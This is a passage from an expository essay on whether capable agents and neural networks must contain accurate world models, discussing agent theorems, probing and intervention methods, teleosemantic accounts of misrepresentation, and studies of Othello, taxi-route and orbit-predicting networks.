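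### Payoffs that vary smoothly

Berke and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on neighbouring quantities having similar payoffs. If each quantity's payoff were random, or if payoffs jumped up and down along the scale, they would expect no code to be more common than any other. They defend the assumption by asking why an animal would perceive a dimension that had no connection with its fitness.

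This is the opposite of the assumption that Prakash, Fields and colleagues made when they counted every possible payoff function equally. Smooth payoffs are more plausible, for the reasons from chemistry and physiology given earlier, but the simulation results depend heavily on assuming them. Suppose we renumbered the 11 quantities at random and let the payoffs vary smoothly along the new numbering. The same simulations would then favour codes that gave one colour to neighbours in the *new* numbering, and those codes would scramble the real order. So selection favours whichever order makes payoffs smooth across many tasks. The simulations don't show that this is the real order, because Berke and colleagues assumed that the two match when they chose their payoff functions.

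The match is still reasonable to expect outside the simulation. Salt affects a frog's eggs and the larvae it eats through different processes, but both effects plausibly depend on the salt's concentration. If many separate processes vary smoothly along the same scale, the most likely reason is that the scale corresponds to something real. This argument relies on what we know about salt, though, so someone who doubts all our perceptions will doubt it too.

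### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to prove the more general claim that any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built or trained, must have learned how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score. Its environment is a set of variables, each with probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but gives it no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor moving to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment.

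Their theorems make three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, as when a doctor judges a patient's risk.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent's *regret*, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one, is at most δ after any mixture of "local" changes. A local change alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by setting it to a fixed value.

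If the agent is optimal, then in almost all such environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If it is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a roughly correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

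The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease. Researchers cure a random share of the patients and tell the agent the size of that share. As the share grows, an optimal agent stops guessing that the patient is ill once the chance of illness falls below one half. If the switch comes when 62.5 per cent of patients remain untreated, the original rate of illness was 0.5/0.625, or 80 per cent. More complicated mixtures of interventions reveal how variables influence one another, including variables the agent never observes.

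The reconstruction covers only variables that influence the score. The third assumption is also extremely demanding, since it requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable, and no animal has faced anything like that. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to cope with fewer changes would still have learned some of the causal relations, but their theorems don't cover this case.

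### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and an action in one state leads to others with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, never acts at random and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

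Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can complete 11 subgoals in a row, 0.07 for 101 subgoals and 0.02 for 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it does reasonably well on long enough sequences. The bound is weak for rare events, because an error of 0.02 is large compared with a probability of 0.001.

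The proof uses bets. Suppose the agent has to try an action 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: reaching a certain state on at most *r* of the tries, or reaching it on more than *r*. If the true probability of reaching the state on each try is 0.35, "more than 6" has a 58 per cent chance and "more than 7" only 40 per cent. The best agent therefore bets on "more" when *r* is 6 and on "at most" when *r* is 7. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the probability is about 7/20.

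By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose only goals are to reach states in a single step can be optimal even if we cannot infer useful limits on the transition probabilities from its choices. It can take the action most likely to succeed without knowing how likely that is.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's main assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The average error of the reconstructed model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents managed longer goals.

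The two theorems require an agent to have different kinds of knowledge. Suppose two features of the environment change together, and one causes the other. An agent that knows what its actions lead to can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which feature is the cause. It needs to know which one is the cause only if someone might interfere with one of the features, as in the earlier theorem.

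Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The policy could be an enormous table that lists a good action for every goal and every possible history. An observer could work out the environment's probabilities from the table, but no entry would stand for any of them. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a capable agent carries information about how its environment behaves, which is the least demanding of the three standards in the first section. The agent may have no internal state that it uses *because* that state stands for a probability.

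### Fewer goals and hidden states

How much an agent must have learned about the world depends on how many goals it can achieve. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the 2025 theorem are unnatural, because being good at them amounts to modelling the environment's probabilities. A bet on whether an action will succeed more than 7 times in 20 is indeed very close to a question about the action's probability of success.

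They instead consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward, assuming all environments are equally likely beforehand. With *n* states and *m* actions, the agent's policy carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. Even a perfect agent's policy for one goal therefore leaves nearly everything about the environment undetermined. This fits the simulations of Berke and colleagues, in which scrambled codes usually won when there was only one task.

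An agent that must achieve several goals, but not every possible goal, needs a partial model. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that an agent that can reliably achieve a limited set of results must have a model of the states and actions involved. For example, a robot arm that can pick up any uncovered block must have learned what happens when it grasps a block within reach, but it need not know what happens when it grasps at one across the room.

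In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only low *average* regret rather than success at every goal, and allows agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. His agents bet on whether a given series of actions will produce a given result. If the result is at least 75 per cent likely or at most 25 per cent likely, an agent with a regret of 2 per cent on such a bet can back the wrong side at most 3 per cent of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish situations that call for opposite, confident bets, even if they look the same at the moment. Similarly, the bark beetle must not give the same signal to smells that call for opposite choices.

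Simple bets of this kind reveal only which result is more likely. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. Even complete knowledge of what each action tends to cause does not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. He also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

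*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the true state. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if δ is below one half, even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after its first move, an agent can pursue the goals in his proof perfectly well by acting at random. It needs knowledge of the world only to decide which bet to take, and it may win without ever finding out that it has won. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

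The goals in his theorem concern the real states of the environment, regardless of what the agent can observe. He points out that if they concerned only the agent's observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

We judge that people are good at reaching doors and catching balls by looking at doors and balls, so we describe these goals in terms of what we perceive. If perception is an interface, as Hoffman claims, people may be succeeding within the interface, and the theorem would not imply that we know what lies behind it. Survival does depend on the real states of the world, whatever those are, but surviving and reproducing are far fewer goals than the theorem requires.

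### Why colour experience could still be false

Each of these results links some kind of variety to some kind of structure.

| What varies | What the system has to do | What its states or choices must reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Context, known from another cue | choose well in each context | differences whose value the context reverses |
| Payoff function | choose well for many different tasks with one fixed percept | which quantities are similar |
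| Environment, in known ways | decide well after every mixture of local changes | causes of the score and how they are related |
| Goals with many steps | succeed nearly as often as possible at every such goal | what each action leads to, and how often |

The first two rows are about the signals inside a creature, and the last two are about what an observer could reconstruct from its choices. In every row, the required structure is limited to what makes a difference to the creature's tasks.

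The results also don't settle what the structured states represent. Two drivers could sort surfaces by reflectance in exactly the same way even if one's experiences truthfully represented reflectances and the other's represented simple colours that nothing has. They would make the same choices even if we changed the lighting or gave them new goals. Every result in the table starts from what a creature does or how much it gains, so each applies equally to both drivers. Nayebi proves that two agents whose memories contain only the distinctions their tasks require must have matching memory states, but only "up to invertible recoding", which means that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. This correspondence doesn't determine what either agent's states represent.

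Colour vision could therefore preserve the similarities among reflectances well enough for thousands of tasks and still misrepresent the colour of every tomato. Errors of degree can persist in the same way. If one walker sees slopes correctly and another sees them as too steep but has adapted to the error, an observer could reconstruct the same model of a hillside from either walker's choices.

Tracking theories rule out the second driver. On those theories, the results on many goals support the view that perception is mostly accurate, because those results give reasons to expect useful tracking. On Mendelovici's theory, varied goals do not constrain the conscious character that gives an experience its content, as long as experiences differ where the tasks require them to.

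## What the features of a neural network represent, and when they are wrong

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. Nobody has that kind of access to the brain of a frog or a person. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what we would still have to do to understand a mind if we had such access to it. Even with a complete record of a network's activity, we would still have to work out what its states mean.

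### How researchers find a feature and test it

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for something. A network that tells animals from objects might have features for fur, scales and feathers, the examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. A feature is sometimes a single unit, but often it is a *direction*, a fixed mixture of many units. Suppose a layer has three units with activations (2, 0, 1), and a feature is the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the feature's strength, 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.

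A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To test whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, researchers run many sentences through the network, record the layer's activations and label each recording "English" or "French". The probe predicts the language from a weighted sum of the activations, and training adjusts the weights until its errors stop falling. If few errors remain, the layer carries the information.

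Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might extract information that the network itself can't. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, since a different probe might have worked.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the feature and see if the output changes to match. In the example with three units, subtracting twice the direction from the activations leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6) and reduces the feature's strength to zero. Adding more of the direction would strengthen the feature.

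Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of millions of games of Othello. The transcripts listed moves, such as "A4", but included no rules or picture of the board. The network's moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. A version trained without a quarter of the possible lines of play did almost as well on the full range of games (99.98 per cent), so it can't simply have memorised sequences.

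Nanda and colleagues then trained a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum, to read from the activations whether each square was empty, held a piece belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. When they added a vector to the activations that changed one square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues had earlier labelled the pieces black and white, and only non-linear probes could recover those labels from the activations.

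Other methods find features without researchers having to decide in advance what to look for. Yetman describes how Templeton and colleagues used such a method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed the feature at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge.

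These interventions can also mislead. Removing a feature may have no effect because another part of the network does the same job. A change in the output may be due to other information in the same activations. Harding therefore suggests, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, checking that probes for other properties still give about the same answers after the intervention.

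### Three conditions, and why error is the hardest

Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and Geiger and colleagues use them too:

- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information to perform its task.
- The pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. The third is included because a representation may be false, while information in this sense is always true, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out. A rock, for example, carries information about the events that shaped it but can't misrepresent them.

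Testing for error is harder because it requires a standard of correctness, which the activations don't supply. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. On her account, an activation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. A researcher could test for this by replacing the activation with one that nouns usually produce and seeing whether the judgement improves. But what counts as an improvement depends on the task. If the task were to guess which sentences hasty readers reject, the original activation might have been better.

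Yetman leaves out the third condition because a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who stays on the highways can cross Toronto with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways, so misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and the map meets that condition, since most of it is wrong.

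Yetman aims to show that language models sometimes rely on representations instead of looking up memorised answers, but takes no position on whether those representations are about text or the world. Some of the paper's evidence suggests that a representation's usefulness can depend on its structure alone. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they gave each code a wrong name but preserved the relations among the colours, the figure was 36 per cent. When they assigned the names at random, it was 13 per cent.

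### A unit that fires for horses and for cows at night

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between two speakers, John and Steve, applies the disjunction problem to neural networks ("interp" is short for interpretability, the study of how networks work internally). Suppose a network that removes noise from pictures has a unit that fires for horses. The unit also fires when the network is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, and the network produces a picture of a horse. A researcher who looks only at correlations will conclude that the unit means "horse or cow at night". John suggests that the unit may be a horse detector that is sometimes wrong.

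The theories from earlier sections, applied to this unit, give different answers.

| Theory | What the unit represents | When it fires for the cow |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tracking | horse or cow at night | true |
| Millikan's, with training as selection | horse, if horses explain why the unit was useful in training | false |
| Neander's, with training as selection | the visual pattern that horses and dark cows share | true |
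| Buckner's | whatever further learning would make it a better sign of | false, if learning would stop it firing for cows |
| Mendelovici's | nothing of its own, unless the network is conscious | neither |

One reader of the dialogue replied that we should look at the predictions the unit leads to. If the network predicts that the animal will look like a horse in daylight, and the animal turns out to be a cow, the network was wrong. If it predicts an even chance of brown fur or black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may be what the unit represents.

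Researchers can test this proposal without knowing the network's history, by switching the unit on and seeing what the later layers do. The proposal also gives a clear standard of error for a network that restores pictures, because researchers can compare its output with the original photograph. But this standard depends on what the output is compared with, so a network that predicts text could be wrong only about text.

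Another reader suggested that a unit's function might depend on future selection. If no cow at night ever appeared in training, nothing in the past counted against the unit firing for one. On this view, the unit was malfunctioning if later training stops it from firing for cows, but it was a working detector of horses and of cows at night if later training preserves the response.

Buckner's theory develops a similar idea, but requires learners to detect their own errors. He excludes networks that need an outside signal for the right answer, because whoever provides the signal has already determined what counts as correct, which a theory of content should explain. This rules out a classifier trained on pictures people have labelled, but not a network that learns by predicting its next input.

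Both versions are hard to apply to a network that has stopped learning. Developers usually fix a network's weights before releasing it, so the only future correction may be a hypothetical one that would have happened if training had continued. That correction depends on which pictures and labels the developers would have used, so the unit's present meaning would depend on a choice nobody has made.

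### Whether training gives a unit a function

John suggests asking what training optimised the unit for. He doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach, but he says that, unlike methods based on correlation, it at least deals with error.

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. If a weight w feeds a unit whose activation is a, each example changes the weight by

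−η × (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w),

where L is the loss and η is a small constant. The middle term is positive if stronger firing would increase the loss on that example and negative if it would reduce it. So the unit responds as it does because of the effects its firing had on past examples, much as a frog's detector exists because of what it did for earlier frogs.

For a classifier that learns from labelled photographs, the result depends on the cows at night in the training set.

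| Cows at night in training | Effect of firing for them | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | firing for horses |
| labelled "cow" | increases the loss | firing for horses but not for cows at night |
| mislabelled "horse" | reduces the loss | firing for whatever the labellers call a horse |

Suppose a unit that helps a network classify horses also fires for cows at night. If the training set contained cows at night labelled "cow", training worked against this response, so it is natural to call it false. If the training set contained no cows at night, every horse the unit helped to classify was also a "horse or cow at night", and we need a further reason to say that the unit represents "horse" instead. If the labellers mistook cows at night for horses too, the unit predicts the labels correctly even though it is wrong about the animals.

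Several readers objected that training improves the network as a whole rather than each of its parts. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units that respond to odd mixtures of things. Suppose one unit fires for horses and cows at night, and another fires for horses and submarines. When both fire, the picture shows a horse, so only the pair represents a horse, though neither unit is faulty.

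Part of this objection doesn't apply to gradient descent, which calculates the effect of each weight separately, while natural selection keeps or discards whole animals. But the effect of a unit's firing depends on the rest of the network. If a later layer detects the horns and corrects the answer, the unit's firing for a cow at night no longer affects the loss, so training creates no pressure to stop it.

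Harding follows Shea, whose theory allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends the theory for machine learning partly for that reason. Harding notes that a trained network's function should be easier to identify than an animal's, because the network's developers wrote down what they were optimising. However, developers usually train language models in stages with different objectives, so a feature may acquire one function in the first stage and another in the second.

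### Error as departure from an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues offer an explanation of error that does not depend on a network's history. They use a task from psychology in which someone sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results.

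A network implements this algorithm if its internal states correspond to the algorithm's steps and changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step. For example, switching the network's state from "the faces match" to "the faces differ" should change its answer just as changing that step would change the algorithm's. In earlier work, Geiger and others found this algorithm in a trained network. They could not match the steps to particular sets of units, but after rotating the space of activations, they could match them to directions in that space.

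Suppose that a network follows the algorithm except when it receives one particular pair of different faces. That pair puts it into the state that matching faces normally cause, and it gives the wrong answer. This is a new form of the disjunction problem, because the state can be interpreted in two ways. The natural interpretation is that the network misrepresents the faces as matching. But a second algorithm, which includes this exception, describes the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the state means "matching faces, or this pair" and is true.

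Geiger and colleagues suggest several reasons why the first algorithm might still be the better explanation. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do next. If the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it, the first algorithm also describes the behaviour that those corrections move the network towards.

These reasons are good when the exceptions are rare, but they weaken as the error becomes more regular. If the network responds to *every* pair of faces in dim light as if they matched, then "matching faces, or faces in dim light" is also a fairly simple description, and it predicts the network's behaviour better. If a state is wrong every time, there are no correct cases for the errors to be exceptions to. This account therefore leaves as little room for permanent error as tracking theories do.

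The choice of algorithm also depends on how freely researchers may match its steps to the network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if any matching is allowed, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, under a few mild assumptions. A researcher with enough ingenuity could make almost any state stand for almost anything. Geiger and colleagues accept such matches as implementations but argue that not all of them explain much. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs, such as arrows pointing up or down in place of faces.

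### Text, beliefs and the world

Language models add another difficulty because many of them learn only from text. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train them further on selected examples or on people's ratings of their answers.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that these histories do not give features the functions that teleosemantics requires for representing the world. It concludes that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects the features towards human beliefs expressed in texts and ratings.

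A reader of the John and Steve dialogue gave the example of methyl methacrylate adhesive, which shops often sell as "plastic epoxy". It isn't chemically an epoxy, but people mix and use it like one, so the mistake rarely matters. A language model could have a feature that is active for anything that texts describe as an epoxy, and that helps the model predict the rest of a product description.

| If the feature means | For this adhesive it is |
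|---|---|
| this is chemically an epoxy | false |
| people believe this is an epoxy | true, if most buyers are fooled |
| the word "epoxy" is likely to appear nearby | true |

The same feature can be false about the world and accurate about text. As Steve points out in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a model that states a common falsehood may still be predicting the next token well, even though people say it has made an error.

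*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about text. It argues that if language models have any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that patterns of co-occurrence aren't random, because they often reflect the structure of the world that people are trying to describe. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also considers it a live possibility that models trained only on text represent the world.

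The world helps explain why these features are useful. "Paris" appears near "France" partly because Paris is in France. But on Millikan's theory, what a feature represents depends on what had to be true for it to help. If everyone had written that Paris was in Spain, a feature linking Paris with Spain would have reduced the loss just as well. For the feature to help in pre-training, people had to write certain things, which supports the ICML paper's conclusion. A theory based on preserved structure can still count the features as representing cities, since the relations among them might match relations among cities whatever the features were selected for.

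Fine-tuning might connect a language model to the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training a model to prefer outputs labelled as true gives it the function of matching the world. But people supply the labels. Suppose raters judge 100 statements and make the same five mistakes every time. A model that tracked the truth would agree with them on 95 statements, and one that tracked their beliefs would agree on all 100, so training would favour the second model. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that a language model gets its connection to the world second-hand from human raters, whereas animals developed theirs by finding food and escaping danger.

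This argument applies only when people's opinions determine the reward. If a model writes a program and the reward depends on whether the program runs correctly, a false belief shared by every rater does not affect the reward.

In Othello-GPT, features that match the transcript almost always match the actual game, because a correct list of moves determines the position on the board. If someone recorded a wrong move, however, the features would match the game in the transcript but misrepresent the one people played.

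### What a reliable misrepresentation would look like

The adhesive is not a case of reliable misrepresentation in Mendelovici's strict sense, even if the feature means "chemically an epoxy", because the feature is true of real epoxies. To meet her definition, a feature must attribute a property that *nothing* it responds to has, and be useful because it tracks something else. To identify such a feature, researchers would need evidence of its meaning that is independent of what it tracks when the network succeeds. Otherwise, they could always say it accurately represents whatever it tracks.

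The way the rest of a network uses a feature might be evidence of what the feature represents. Early chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Imagine a network that learned to predict measurements from experiments with burning wood and candles, without learning from anything people wrote. One of its features falls as something burns, and later layers use that feature to predict both how long the fire will last and how much lighter the remains will be. These predictions work well for wood. But magnesium gets heavier when it burns, because it combines with oxygen. If the network predicts that magnesium will get lighter, it makes the same mistake that a believer in phlogiston would.

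One failure would not show that the quantity is a false representation, because it might correctly represent the remaining fuel while a later layer applied a false rule about weight. Researchers could increase the quantity and see which predictions change. If the predicted weight of the unburnt object, length of the fire and loss of weight all rose, the quantity would represent something that the object contains and fire releases. If only the last layer before the weight prediction linked burning with getting lighter, the false rule would better explain the failure.

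Even the first result would support a false content only if a state's meaning comes from its role in the system, a view called conceptual role semantics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Piantadosi and Hill have applied this view to language models, but doubts that the models' processing is of the right kind. On Millikan's theory, the quantity represents the remaining fuel, because it was useful in training by corresponding to that fuel, and it was accurate every time the network watched a candle burn.

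## Networks that perform well with an incorrect model of their subject

Researchers have trained networks that predict their subject well but fail at a closely related task. Such a network might represent its subject falsely. It might instead correctly represent something narrower, such as which moves are legal in a game but not where the pieces are. Or it might have no unified representation, only many separate rules that work on familiar inputs.

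The way a network fails can help show whether it has a single false representation of its subject, a correct representation of something narrower, or a set of separate rules. A single false representation should cause matching errors in every task that relies on it. A correct but narrower one should cause errors only in tasks that need what it leaves out. Separate rules should cause errors that aren't consistent with any single model of the subject.

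### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-west, east", but no map. One network learned from the shortest routes between intersections and another from random walks. The first found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys, and both networks predicted legal turns nearly every time.

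A network's ability to produce legal turns is weak evidence that it has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues ran a harder test with detours, in which they randomly replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

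| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first network fail.

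Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, it looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

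Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the same network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and disagreed. They found a direction in its activations for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from these directions with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To check that the network uses these directions, they took a taxi one turn from its destination and replaced the direction for its position with the one for another intersection, one turn from the destination on a different side. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

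Beckmann and colleagues trace the strange map to a different fault. The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into 1,600 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the taxi's position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The correct signal was weakest on long rides that were still far from their destination, which hardly ever occurred in training. When the researchers strengthened it after every turn, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. On rides with frequent detours, the success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

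This network therefore has an accurate map but sometimes misrepresents where the taxi is on it. This is an ordinary error that can be harmful, like the rat's in the first section. It is often harmless here because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions and are the easiest to confuse.

A probe could read the taxi's position from the network trained on shortest routes 91 per cent of the time, so the network carries that information. But swapping positions usually had the expected effect for only 15 per cent of intersections, and the network failed every ride in Beckmann and colleagues' detour test. It represents the direction of the destination to within about 26 degrees. The best description is that it has an accurate compass and rules for common routes, but no unified map.

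Newer networks do somewhat better on the same test. A smaller network trained on random walks completed 77.5 per cent of rides with detours. Training a network of that size to also predict its own next internal state improved its internal representation of the streets, but raised the completion rate only to 78.5 per cent.

### Orbits and Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained one on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its squared error in predicting a planet's position 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming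 that the planet stayed still.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, but its answers were poor. To see what law these answers implied, they used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple model that was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

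The orbits may not contain enough information to work out the forces. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet and a heavier one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier star, so a network could predict orbits perfectly without any information about the planets' masses. The experiment partly allows for this, because the extra training included two true forces from each test orbit, and after that only the distance varied. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal how their masses compare, the network's answers still implied the wrong law.

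We would expect five unrelated formulas if the network had no unified representation of force. However, the formulas describe what the network learned from the extra training, and it may predict orbits by another, perfectly accurate method.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of such a method in their own networks. They first identified a fault in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens and gave the network no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. The network learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers as coordinates and added noise during training so that the networks could handle small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and tested how well linear probes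 could read off the force and the shape of the ellipse, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also made better long-range predictions. They seem to work as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse and following it. Their model is accurate but narrower than a model of gravity, since the simulated orbits are ellipses. A good test would be to simulate a passing star that pulls the planet off its ellipse. A network that only fits ellipses should then fail, while one that computes forces might still predict the planet's path if it could take account of the passing star.

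These results come only from probes, as Liu and colleagues did not change the represented ellipse to see whether the predictions changed. The high score for force is also less surprising than it looks. Over a short step, a planet's next position is twice its current position, minus its previous one, plus a small term proportional to the force per unit of mass. A network given only two positions must compute that term to predict the next one. It could do so because every star in Liu and colleagues' simulation had the same pull. In the original study the stars' masses varied, so two positions would not have been enough.

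Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. This was a small test of whether the models would recognise an unlabelled quantity, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

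### Boards recovered from Othello moves

The Othello network in the last section, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), is the best-known evidence for the hypothesis that predicting sequences can produce an accurate internal model. According to the summary of that study and later ones in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to determine which moves are legal. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven families of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also supports the hypothesis.

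As with the taxis, the results depended heavily on the training data. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues forced two Othello networks to continue from moves they had not chosen. The network trained on randomly generated games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players rarely make bad moves, so championship games contain few of the positions that follow them.

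A 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues seems to count against even the better networks. They trained networks further to report the whole board. The reported board often had pieces of the wrong colour but exactly the same legal moves as the real board. In another experiment, they taught a network arbitrary labels for a few positions, then had it label others. It was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. These networks may represent only the legal moves, which would again be an accurate representation of something narrower.

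This is hard to accept for networks like Li and colleagues', because in the interventions described in the last section, editing a single square changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. Results from the 2025 study itself also suggest that the networks learn more than the legal moves. When trained to judge which colour had more pieces, a network that had already learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. The experiment with labels shows what a network tends to learn from a hundred examples, which may be only part of what it represents. A more direct test would be to edit a square that doesn't affect the legal moves now but will several moves later. If the later predictions changed correctly, the network would be using a representation of the board itself.

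### Agents trained to predict value

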